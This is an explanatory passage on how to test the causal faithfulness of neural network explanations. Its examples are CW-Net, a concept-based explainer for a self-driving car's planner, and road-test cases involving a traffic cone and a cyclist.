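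Even a successful replacement has limits, because it may create a combination of activations that no real image would produce, with one channel from a bright photograph and the rest from a dark one. The result also depends on which successful detection is used for comparison. Comparing the miss with a brightened photograph can identify the channels that carry the effect of the shadow, while comparing it with a photograph without the van might identify different channels. Both results could be correct, because a miss can have more than one cause.

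### The car and the traffic cone

Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes a driverless car that repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone during a road test in Las Vegas. The operator assumed that the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. This deletion test, done without artificial patches, ruled out the cone as the cause.

The car had a system called CW-Net, developed by MIT and the driverless-car company Motional, which displayed the concept "stopped vehicle" when no such vehicle was there. CW-Net explains a planner, the network that decides where the car should drive, rather than an object detector. It is part of the planner and converts the planner's internal activations into concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the last part of the planner then has to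 use these concepts to choose a path. Kenny and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

Tomov, a co-author who works at Motional, calls the explanations causally faithful. This is fair for the step from the concept to the braking, because the design forces the decision to go through the concepts, but it doesn't cover the earlier step from the sensors to the concept. Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's training data but describes no test of this. Setting the concept to zero on the same stretch of road would at least show whether the car stopped only because of the concept.

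Removing an object can also confirm the wrong explanation. In another case from the same project, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's display indicated that it wasn't, and follow-up analyses found that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. If the researchers had removed the cyclist, the car would presumably have driven on, and the driver's explanation would have seemed correct.
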